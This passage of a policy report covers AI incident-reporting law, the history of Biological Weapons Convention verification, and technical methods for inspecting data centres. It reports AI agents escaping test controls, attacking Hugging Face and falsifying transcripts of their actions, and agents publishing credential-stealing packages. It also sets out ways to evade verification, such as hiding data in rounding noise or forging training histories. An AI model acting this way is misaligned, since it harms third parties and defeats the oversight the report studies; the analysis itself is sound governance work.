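| EU notification | Developers of models above the EU's compute threshold | That a model has crossed the threshold or will | Within two weeks | European Commission | The Commission |
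| EU incident report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission |
| California risk summary | Large frontier developers | Their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months | Office of Emergency Services | State lawyers, under general powers |
| California incident report | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | State lawyers, under general powers |
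| New York filings (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Ownership and contacts; safety incidents | Before developing or operating a model; within 72 hours of an incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | That office and the attorney general |
| System cards and safety frameworks | Developers, by choice or under state law | Test results, safeguards, internal policies | Usually at release | The public | Anyone able to test the released model |

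A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. Companies began publishing both voluntarily, before California made the frameworks compulsory for large developers. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests in a system card once they have access to the model. They can't do that while the model is used only inside the company, so for development-stage rules these documents are as hard to check as a CBM.

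California's quarterly summaries are the closest counterpart to a confidence-building measure, because they cover a developer's internal work and depend on what it chooses to examine. The Institute for Law & AI's article on California, a companion to its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, points out that developers must submit summaries only of the assessments they decide to carry out. A developer that studies its internal risks less thoroughly has less to report and still complies with the law.

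The state's incident reports have other limits. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require that physical harm has already happened. A developer would have to report a foreign government's theft of its frontier model's weights only if the theft led to death or injury. The fourth kind covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only where this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence. In a report, the developer gives the incident's date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The emergency office cannot require a technical investigation or a second report. Other developers exposed to the same failure do not receive the report, and the public sees only a yearly aggregate.

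California's governor has asked state agencies, by executive order, to recommend amendments to the definition that would cover cases in which a developer loses control of a model. LawAI proposes that developers report any theft of unreleased weights, circumvention of controls by a model, or autonomous cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. The proposal would also give the emergency office power to compel records and testimony, and to examine the systems with outside experts.

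### The gap in European incident reporting

The EU has a stronger recipient for reports, the Commission, which also enforces the Act. The weakness is the Act's definition of an incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as a medical device, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

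LawAI applies the wording to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) got past the test's controls, 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of what they had done. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The only remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, which lawyers appear to read as harm to physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the attack, even though it was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

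The Commission tried to close this gap in its guidelines by adding "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the definition. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording. LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive and argues that it covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts.

The Act may also miss incidents at the development stage, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. The incident probably came under the Act because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the compromise of Hugging Face. If OpenAI had used only the internal model, the reporting duty might not have covered the same attack.

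OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but it did not report another in May 2026. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It proposes a clearer definition, a duty to report incidents involving purely internal models if they have effects in the EU, and some protection from penalties for developers that come forward, as aviation regulators offer.

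All three incidents had victims outside the company, who had their own logs and reasons to complain. When a model deceives its developer during an internal research project, there is no outside victim to report it, so a regulator would learn of it only from the developer or someone who works there.

### Whether unchecked declarations help

The argument for declarations is that they commit whoever makes them to a specific account. An intelligence agency that finds a laboratory can check whether it was declared, and has reason to ask questions if it wasn't. Anyone searching for hidden data centres could likewise exclude the declared ones and concentrate on the rest. It is also easier to prove that a declaration is false than that a laboratory has a forbidden purpose. To show that Form A was false, an accuser needs to establish only that an undeclared laboratory existed and met the form's criteria.

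A mismatch is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states fill in their forms carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts see a 5% chance that a state has a covert programme, and then discover a laboratory it should have listed. If honest states omit such a laboratory 10% of the time and cheats omit it 80% of the time, the discovery multiplies the odds of a covert programme by eight, and the chance rises to about 30%. If honest states omit it 40% of the time, the odds only double, and the chance rises to just under 10%. The accidental errors that Shearer and colleagues describe therefore help cheats, because a government caught with an unlisted laboratory can plausibly blame a confused official. Filing on time is also almost no evidence of honesty, since a careful cheat would do the same.

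A false CBM does not breach the Convention, because the measures are not legally binding. Some American state laws are stricter. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million, and New York's attorney general can also sue over false statements. Such rules are most useful when a report contains facts. "We held no model above this size on 1 March" is either true or false, whereas a company can defend its assessment that internal risk was low as an honest opinion, even in hindsight. LawAI similarly prefers observable events in incident reports because they leave less to the developer's judgement.

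Governments also learn about their own facilities and rules by preparing declarations. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that the process had shown them which laboratories they had and where their regulations were weak. Developers might benefit in the same way if they had to run proper systems for detecting incidents. LawAI recommends this requirement so that a company cannot avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

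The burden of declarations falls mostly on honest parties. A third of the contact points surveyed in Geneva spend more than two weeks on the return, and in small countries the same few people also prepare reports for other treaties. Adding a form could therefore reduce the number of returns. This objection is weaker for AI, because companies that can fund a frontier training run can also pay staff to prepare declarations. They would worry more about security, since a detailed declaration of where they keep unreleased weights would help a thief.

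Missing a year can also hurt an honest government politically. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* states that Germany filed no return in 2026, for the first time in 40 years. It says this reinforces suspicions, which a Russian ambassador voiced that May, that Germany runs a military biological programme in Ukraine. A missing return is very poor evidence of such a programme, because many governments file irregularly. Russia has also proposed a new form on military biological work abroad, and some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees feared that governments would use the answers for disinformation.

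A party that cheats can cite its returns as a record of cooperation. This benefit is probably small where hardly anyone reads the returns, but it could be larger for AI, where a long, technical safety report may reassure legislators who cannot test it. The Soviet case suggests that the main danger is treating a filing as evidence of compliance. The Soviet returns did little harm to the United States, which did not treat them that way.

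Unchecked declarations are useful when someone else holds evidence about the same facts. For AI, those facts include how many chips a site has, which can be compared with the supplier's sales records, and how much electricity it uses, which the power company measures. Current AI reports contain few such facts. California's summaries consist of the developer's own judgements, and New York's disclosure statement need not mention any model.

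## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left out inspectors because they doubted that inspection could work and thought a ban was worth having without it. The parties have since tried twice to add some form of verification, first in talks that collapsed in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support, and then in a working group whose last scheduled session opened in December 2026.

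### The bargain of 1972

In the late 1960s, most proposals at the disarmament talks in Geneva covered chemical and biological weapons together, but in July 1969 Britain submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. British officials had concluded that no inspection system could reliably check such a ban, because a weapons programme could use the same laboratories and fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) as a vaccine company. They preferred an unverified ban to none. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale and still valued them, so Western governments would not give them up without inspection, and a joint treaty would have had to wait for an agreement on how to inspect them.

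President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and supported the British draft treaty. His advisers thought the weapons too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A ban would also discourage poorer states from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. Since Nixon had already decided to destroy the American stockpile, the United States gave up little by joining the treaty, and a hidden Soviet programme seemed unlikely to upset the nuclear balance. The treaty therefore hardly needed inspectors to meet the standard of "adequate verification" that American officials used in the 1970s.

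The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, insisted until March 1971 on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. After it dropped that demand, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August. Britain had wanted the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but the final text left this out. It provides for consultation between parties under Article V and for complaints to the Security Council under Article VI. Any permanent member of the Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto an investigation.

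The judgement that nobody would much want biological weapons was wrong, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the convention. The British doubts about inspection were harder to dismiss, and in 1991 the parties asked a group of experts to examine them.

### What the experts found

The group, known as VEREX, met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. Its mandate was to identify measures that could determine whether a state was breaking Article I, and to examine them only "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The political question of whether to adopt any of them was left for later. VEREX's *Report* (1993) lists 21 possible measures, though the experts later modified the list.

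| Where | Kind of measure | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off site | Information monitoring | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers and production; information sharing between states |
| Off site | Data exchange | Declarations; notifications |
| Off site | Remote sensing | Surveillance by satellite, by aircraft and from the ground |
| Off site | Inspection from outside | Sampling and identification; observation; auditing |
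| On site | Exchange visits | International arrangements for visits |
| On site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling and identification; medical examination |
| On site | Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by personnel |

The experts assessed each measure against six criteria: the amount and quality of information it would provide; whether it could distinguish prohibited work from permitted work; whether it could resolve doubts about compliance; the equipment and staff it would need; its financial, legal and safety implications; and its effects on research, industry and commercial secrets.

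No single measure could reliably show whether a state was breaking the Convention, and the experts considered some measures inherently unable to distinguish prohibited from permitted work. For example, a satellite can photograph a building with large ventilation equipment, but the building might be a vaccine plant. An inspector inside can identify a fermenter but can't tell what its owner will grow in it next month.

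The experts then examined five combinations of measures. One joined declarations, information sharing, satellite surveillance and visual inspection, and another combined several kinds of on-site inspection. The experts wanted to know whether a combination could achieve more than the sum of its separate measures. They found that it could in some cases, because one measure could help focus another. For instance, if a plant declares its fermenter capacity, a visitor can compare that figure with the tanks on the floor. The experts named declarations most often as useful in combination with other measures.

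Combining measures left some weaknesses in place and sometimes made the limitations worse. The experts did not assess the cumulative effect of the five combinations or propose any of them as a verification system. They concluded by consensus that some of the measures would help strengthen the Convention. This encouraged supporters of inspection, but it left open whether any combination could catch a determined cheat.

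The Netherlands and Canada had carried out a trial inspection at a large vaccine facility, and Britain had held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, where a company tries out production on a small scale. All three governments said that the access they gave had not compromised commercial confidentiality.

These trials are the best evidence in the VEREX report that companies can admit inspectors without losing secrets. But the governments were reporting on exercises they had organised themselves, either at home or with an ally. A company might have more to fear from a rival state's inspectors. The finding also concerns only confidentiality, and a visit that protects every secret might miss a weapons programme. The experts recorded that the protection of commercial information needed further work before all delegations could agree on it.

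### The protocol of 2001

At a special conference in 1994, the parties generally considered the report a good basis for further work (BWC Special Conference, 1994). The conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the Convention. By 2001, after more than six years of talks, the group had a 343-page draft full of brackets around disputed wording. Tóth, who also chaired this group, replaced this draft with a 218-page compromise text, usually called the draft protocol.

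The protocol would have required each party to declare the facilities and activities most relevant to the Convention, including biodefence work. International staff would have made "transparency visits" to declared facilities chosen at random. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, other parties could have sought an explanation. If they suspected a violation, they could have requested an investigation, either of a particular facility or in the field, where inspectors might examine an unusual outbreak of disease. Investigations could have extended to undeclared sites. A new international organisation would have run the system, and the protocol was to take effect once 65 states had ratified it.

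When the final round of negotiations opened on 23 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states spoke in favour of finishing the protocol based on Tóth's text. On the third day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it, even with changes.

### The American objections and the replies

*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the published text of Mahley's speech, gives the US reasons for rejecting the protocol. Graham Pearson, a former head of Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, wrote the fullest early reply, *The US Rejection of the Protocol at the Eleventh Hour Damages International Security* (2001).

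Mahley began by saying that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of facilities potentially relevant to the Convention, and that their number and locations changed often. Almost any facility doing biological work on some scale could divert it to weapons. Pearson did not dispute the figures, but pointed out that the protocol asked for declarations of the most relevant facilities, not a complete register. That makes the task manageable, but a weapons programme could use other facilities.

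Mahley also objected that any practical list of sites to declare would be incomplete, and he called the sites on it "an almost randomly-selected set". A state could hide a large effort in buildings that the rules did not require it to declare. Pearson answered that declarations were only one part of the system. Other parties could question an omission and, if the answer did not satisfy them, request an investigation. He compared the information from each measure to pieces of a jigsaw, which would either form a consistent picture or show where something was missing. His reply is persuasive where another government already has some reason to be suspicious, but it offers little against a programme that nobody has noticed, because a government requesting an investigation has to name a place to look.

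Visits would then cover only a sample of the declared sites, which were themselves a sample of the relevant ones. Mahley argued that this "twice-removed randomness" would not deter anyone, and that most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating. Pearson estimated that American industrial facilities would receive at most seven visits a year.

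Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country declares 100 sites and receives seven random visits a year, each to a different site. A weapons programme at one of those sites has a 7% chance of a visit in any year and about a 50% chance over ten years. If visitors recognise the programme only one time in five, the chance of exposure over ten years falls to about 13%. If the government puts the programme at an undeclared site, random visits will never find it. Mahley was therefore right that the visits alone would be a weak deterrent.

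The protocol's supporters relied on more than random visits. The journal's editorial described declarations, visits and investigations as mutually reinforcing, and said they were meant to make a government less certain that it could hide a programme. Investigations would also target suspicious sites. Pearson and the editorial both mentioned the military biological sites at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg, which had worked on offensive weapons for the Soviet Union and whose later activities remained unclear. Mahley partly conceded this point the same day. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he told reporters that investigations of particularly suspicious places, including undeclared sites, might have some value but would not be effective within this protocol.

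Mahley's fourth objection was that visitors could learn a company's secrets. They could infer its market and profits from the capacity of its plant, or learn a production method from the layout of its equipment. The protocol let the company hide such things, but hiding them might look suspicious, and a competitor or hostile government could then make accusations that were expensive to refute. Pearson replied that the declarations did not ask for commercial secrets and that the protocol protected them more strongly than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already exposed some of the same companies to inspection. Health and safety regulators visited drug plants far more often than the new organisation would. He also corrected Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, who had said Libyan and Iraqi inspectors could poke around American drug companies. The protocol gave no state a right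 to send its own inspectors, and it let a host state refuse international inspectors of a particular nationality.

Pearson had the stronger argument about commercial secrets, because the trial inspections and the experience of chemical companies both supported it. Mahley denied that the drug industry's lobbying had determined the American decision.

Defence secrets were a more serious problem. The United States had the largest biodefence programme in the talks, so it had the most to expose. Mahley saw no good scope for a declaration requirement, because a narrow one would let cheats hide and a broad one would reveal which threats the United States was studying and perhaps where its defences were weak. Pearson answered that other countries with biodefence programmes had judged the risk acceptable, and that the protocol explicitly protected the right to defensive research and did not require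 states to declare national security information.

Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* reported on secret American work that included Project Clear Vision. It also reported, as Pearson noted, that administration officials said the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Pearson thought the projects would have alarmed other countries less if the United States had declared them. That may be true of declaring their existence and general aims, but it is less clear that a government could show visitors a working copy of a Soviet bomblet without revealing how well it worked.

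The last objection is the hardest to answer. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, beyond anything most countries would have accepted. Mahley said that even these "would still not provide useful, accurate, or complete information". If he was right, more access would not solve the problem, because what inspectors saw would be consistent with both lawful and unlawful purposes.

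VEREX had already accepted that no single measure could settle whether work was prohibited, but it had found that combining measures could improve the chances of telling prohibited work from permitted work. Pearson argued that the United States was applying a new national standard instead of the one it had helped write into the group's mandate. He thought the measures should be compared with the Convention alone, which provided for no mandatory declarations, visits or investigations of this kind, and judged by whether they would make a potential violator noticeably more afraid of exposure.

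The two men were partly answering different questions. Mahley asked whether the protocol would reveal illicit programmes reliably enough to justify its burdens, and Pearson asked whether it would improve on having nothing. An inconclusive inspection can still be useful if it forces a government to move equipment, invent a cover story and tell its staff to repeat it. But that benefit is hard to measure, while the burdens on a country with many laboratories and secrets are fairly plain. Mahley told reporters that having no protocol was better than having this one, but would not say whether that was true of every possible protocol.

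The negotiations worked by consensus, and the group broke up on 17 August without even agreeing on a report of its proceedings. Pearson urged the other states to go ahead and hope that the United States would join later, but they did not.

### Why chemical inspection is easier

Many of the negotiators took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. It opened for signature in 1993, and its inspectors regularly visit declared chemical plants. Mahley explained why he thought this model would not work for biological weapons. The chemicals used to make chemical weapons also have civilian uses, but for economic reasons companies make them in a limited number of plants. Because the substances are toxic and corrosive, those plants need recognisable equipment. Inspectors can therefore work through a list of sites and treat any such plant missing from it as suspicious, whereas an undeclared biology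 laboratory is usually an ordinary laboratory.

The quantities involved also make chemical inspectors' work easier. A military stockpile of nerve agent runs to tonnes, which a state has to make, store and move. Microbes reproduce, so a state can keep a small culture in a freezer and grow a large amount when needed. The chemical treaty also has agreed lists of substances that determine what states declare and what inspectors check. VEREX received a paper arguing that many verification measures would first require such lists for biological agents, and that they would be difficult to draw up.

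The contrast is only partial. Toxins fall under both treaties, and Pearson stressed that chemical and biological agents form a continuum. The chemical treaty also has a purpose test like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention. Its routine inspections mostly check plants that a state has already declared, and in the treaty's first 25 years no state requested a challenge inspection, the kind meant for suspected violations. But the comparison suggests which features of a technology make inspection work.

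| Feature that helps inspectors | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Few places can do the forbidden work | Limited number of suitable plants | Thousands of laboratories and factories |
| Those places are recognisable | Special equipment for toxic and corrosive materials | Ordinary biological equipment |
| They are slow to build, move or convert | Usually | Often not |
| The forbidden work requires large quantities | Tonnes for military use | A small culture can be enough to start |
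| An inspector can tell forbidden from permitted work | Often, from the substance and the amount | Often only by knowing the purpose |
| An inspector can do so without learning secrets | Usually, with agreed limits on access | Harder, especially in biodefence |
| Destroying the forbidden item has a lasting effect | Replacing a stockpile takes time and materials | A hidden sample can replace it |

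These features are not equally important. More money and staff can compensate for a large number of sites, and careful access rules can protect many secrets. But more visits will not help much if an inspector in the right room still cannot tell whether the work is forbidden. A comparison with AI therefore has to cover what an inspector could learn inside a data centre as well as how many data centres there are. Copies of a trained model also resemble the hidden culture, because one surviving copy can replace all the others.

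### The attempt to reopen the question

Revill notes that the parties did not formally discuss verification for two decades after 2001. They met yearly on subjects such as national laws and disease surveillance, and kept exchanging confidence-building measures. The United States helped change this in 2021, when Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, proposed a group to examine further measures, including some that might "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up the present working group, which also decides by consensus and has compliance and verification as one of its seven subjects.

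In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. Such a system might make some of VEREX's off-site measures much cheaper. It could search scientific publications, trade records and the yearly returns that few officials read, and flag sites for closer examination. That would partly address Mahley's complaint about random visits. But it would not give anyone the right to enter a suspicious site, and it could not determine the purpose of a laboratory whose owner keeps the relevant records off the network. Rival governments would also have to agree on who builds the system and supplies its data.

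A week later, the working group's chair circulated a text that shows how far the parties were from restoring the protocol. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends setting up another working group, on compliance and verification, but would not create any inspectors. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site measures, investigations and possibly an international agency. The draft also encourages states to try out verification measures with industry, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands did more than 30 years earlier.

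Even this modest step caused disagreement at the August 2026 session. The United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" arrangements, according to CBW Events, while India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all parties. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors to the draft report in recent sessions, though they objected to more than verification. If declarations stayed voluntary, an AI system would have to work largely from public information and whatever governments chose to provide.

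The Dutch facilitator found a compromise on the last day, 21 August. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the new group's topics would follow the structure of Article I: prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. The delegates accepted this within minutes. The compromise is close to the mandate that VEREX received in 1991, so after four years of talks the parties had mostly agreed to ask the same questions again. They may have agreed easily because the wording didn't commit them to any answers.

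By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Agreement on each paragraph is provisional, though, and lapses if the parties fail to adopt the whole report. The remaining disputes included the role of consensus in the new bodies and the control of exports, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested. Some states want easier access to biological technology for peaceful use, and others want to keep their right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon.

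Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned his colleagues in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reported that some delegates were already wondering privately whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the report, thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. Under that treaty, governments could focus on investigating alleged use of biological weapons, which is likely to leave victims and samples. That task would be easier, but governments would be retreating from verifying the ban on development and possession.

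The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to settle the remaining text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). If the delegates adopt a report, it goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which would have to approve the new verification group before it could start work. Under the 2025 draft, the group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, sixty years after the Convention opened for signature.

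## Checking what a known data centre is running

Inspectors admitted to a declared data centre can count the chips, but a chip that is training a forbidden model looks the same as one that is answering customers' questions. The inspectors have to establish that the declared work took place as described and that the chips did nothing else on a large scale, without seeing the developer's weights, data or code. The United States rejected the 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect commercial and defence secrets, and an AI developer has even more to lose, since anyone who copies its weights has the finished product.

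Baker and colleagues propose handling the secrets in "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so they can trust the results. The developer controls the room around them, blocks cables and radio signals, and monitors what people carry out, so it can limit what gets out to a single "pass" or "fail". The developer loads its full declaration into the cluster, including weights, training data, code and records of how the chips spent their time. Software in the cluster compares the declaration with evidence from the data centre, and can then test the declared model for whatever the rule forbids. The group still lists building such a cluster as an open problem.

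The evidence itself could come from the chips, from the cables between them, or from instruments such as power meters.

### Security features in the chips

A chip with "secure boot" starts only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. If the inspectors approve that software, it can keep a record of each job. It would issue a certificate, signed with a secret key inside the chip, listing the code and data that went in and the model or output that came out. The developer would have to label in advance where the weights and the training data will sit in memory. The software could then check these labels against how the data move. During training, for example, the chips regularly combine their updates to the weights, so if data labelled as something else went through this process, the label would be shown to be false.

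A developer might delete the certificate for a run it wants to hide. To prevent this, each chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, and inspectors would compare that count with the number they received.

No other method gives such a full view, but inspectors have to trust the developer's own chips and the companies that designed and made them. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips deserve this trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Inspectors could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan them for hidden circuits, but nobody could patch a flaw they found in the hardware. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

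Some of the technology for this already exists. Several chip designers offer or have announced "confidential computing", which lets two parties feed secret data to an agreed program without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. Developers have also released a limited version of the certificates as open-source software. But a government could still evade every version built so far by disguising its weights as other data or by tampering with the chip.

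### Taps on the network

A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a device on the cables can observe part of the work without relying on the chips. The device would log a random sample of the traffic, including the small programs, called kernels, that tell the chips what to calculate. Inspectors would re-run some of the kernels on the logged inputs in a trusted cluster and compare the results with the logged outputs. Traffic that could not have come from any declared job would suggest hidden work.

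Both the developer and the inspectors have to trust the tap. The developer may fear that it is spying on the cluster or could sabotage it, and the inspectors may fear that the developer has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on a simple open design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and seal the rest in cases that show any tampering. Vetting the tap is hard, but easier than vetting a leading AI chip, because the tap does only one job and engineers can add it to existing equipment.

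The best place for a tap is between individual chips. Traffic there flows at around a terabyte per second through proprietary links, so manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to add one. Links between servers are slower and more standardised, but they carry less of the evidence. Even there, a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. The developer would also have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic. The largest gap is that nobody has worked out how to show from such logs that a cluster ran only the declared program.

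### Committing to everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the tap to the edge of the site, where there are far fewer cables. A device there would compute a hash of all the data passing in or out. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula produces from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the developer would keep the data.

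Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there run the declared model on each recorded question and check that it gives the recorded answer. If the developer had secretly served a different model, the answers would not match. The sample can be small however much traffic the site handles. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will include at least one false record 96% of the time.

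The design is attractive mainly because the two governments do not need to agree on a processor they both trust. Each side supplies some of the components and monitors the other side's through passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that copy a light signal but cannot alter it. The developer can therefore see that only hashes reach the inspectors. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two.

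A developer could still smuggle results out inside permitted traffic. It could hide a message in the headers of data packets or in the timing between them. To prevent this, the device overwrites the headers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The text that a model writes is harder to clean. Replaying the work on other hardware gives slightly different numbers because of rounding, so inspectors must tolerate small deviations, which a developer could use to encode about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes every replay identical would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published some, apparently with little loss of speed.

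The proposal makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it does not detect the work itself, as its inventors acknowledge. It is therefore less suited to enforcing rules against training or holding a forbidden model, which a developer could break while keeping the model on site. The inventors have not built the device yet, but they expect a small team of engineers to need only a few months to produce a demonstration.

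### Re-running the declared work

Inspectors can check a developer's training records by repeating some of the computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to use this to enforce rules on training. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask which transcript explains each snapshot. They and the developer then retrain part of the model from that transcript, under secure conditions, to see whether this reproduces the snapshot. A snapshot that no transcript can reproduce is evidence of an undeclared run.

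Shavit adapted an earlier technique called proof-of-learning, and his version still relies on software in the developer's chips. Baker and colleagues describe a method that works without such software. Inspectors choose random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them in a trusted cluster. To check a deployed model, they regenerate a random sample of its answers. They need to trust only the machines in the cluster, but the developer has to store users' conversations temporarily, which raises privacy problems.

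The results will rarely match exactly, because chips add long lists of numbers in varying order and the order affects the rounding. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove this variation with fairly little overhead when serving a model. For training, inspectors would have to allow a margin for it, and some experiments suggest that the random differences are small compared with those caused by cheating.

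A more determined developer could fake the whole history by taking the finished model it wants to disguise, inventing a series of checkpoints that lead to it, and designing data to make each step look genuine. The best defence is to make the developer start from verifiably random weights and train on its data in a verifiably random order, because shuffling would break up a carefully arranged sequence. Inspectors can also check that each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it was most recently trained on, as real models do. If the developer joins two runs together, only one segment will look wrong and a random sample will probably miss it, so inspectors need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

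A developer could also cheat by writing a program that appears to train a model but only copies finished weights hidden in the training data. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the program has the normal structure of a training program. Researchers have tested these defences only on a limited scale, and nobody has proved that they rule out every forgery.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

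Re-running can confirm everything in a declaration, but it can't reveal what the developer left out. To find omissions, inspectors estimate how much computing the site did in total and subtract the declared work. Meters on each server can show when its chips were active and how much power they used. Because the meters sit outside the chips, the two sides can vet them much as they would vet a network tap. If the developer was hiding work, its declared jobs would seem to have taken longer than they should, or the chips would have used more power than those jobs needed.

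The difficulty is scale. Suppose each chip does an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak. In ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 chips can do 10^4 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5%, it could be off by about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing in 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
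| Amount within a 5% error | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Largest error that still exposes a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP | 32% | 3.2% |
| Largest error that still exposes a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP | 3.2% | 0.32% |

With the same instruments, inspectors would notice a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, at the smaller site but miss it at the larger one. The strictest treaty proposal bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size could escape notice at either site. A developer that can hide 5% of its computing each quarter without detection can also spread one forbidden run over several quarters.

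The error may be larger than 5%. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Baker and colleagues report that the share of peak speed actually used ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. If the inspectors assume 40% but the developer has secretly reached 50%, it can finish its declared work in 80% of the time and use the other 20% as it likes. At the site with 10,000 chips, that gives it 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, about five times the amount in the table.

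Inspectors could protect themselves by assuming very high efficiency, but then honest developers with less skilled engineers would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest helping those developers improve, though this would be awkward between rivals. Inspectors could also compare detailed power use with the pattern each declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues still expect methods outside the chip to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. Accounting is therefore a reasonable way to check compliance with a rule aimed at the very largest runs, but a poor way to check a low limit at a large site.

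### Telling training from serving

If a rule restricts training but lets developers serve existing models freely, inspectors might only need to look for signs of training, rather than account for everything a data centre runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this as one way to show that a site is not carrying out a large training run, though they expect it to be difficult against a state that is trying to hide one.

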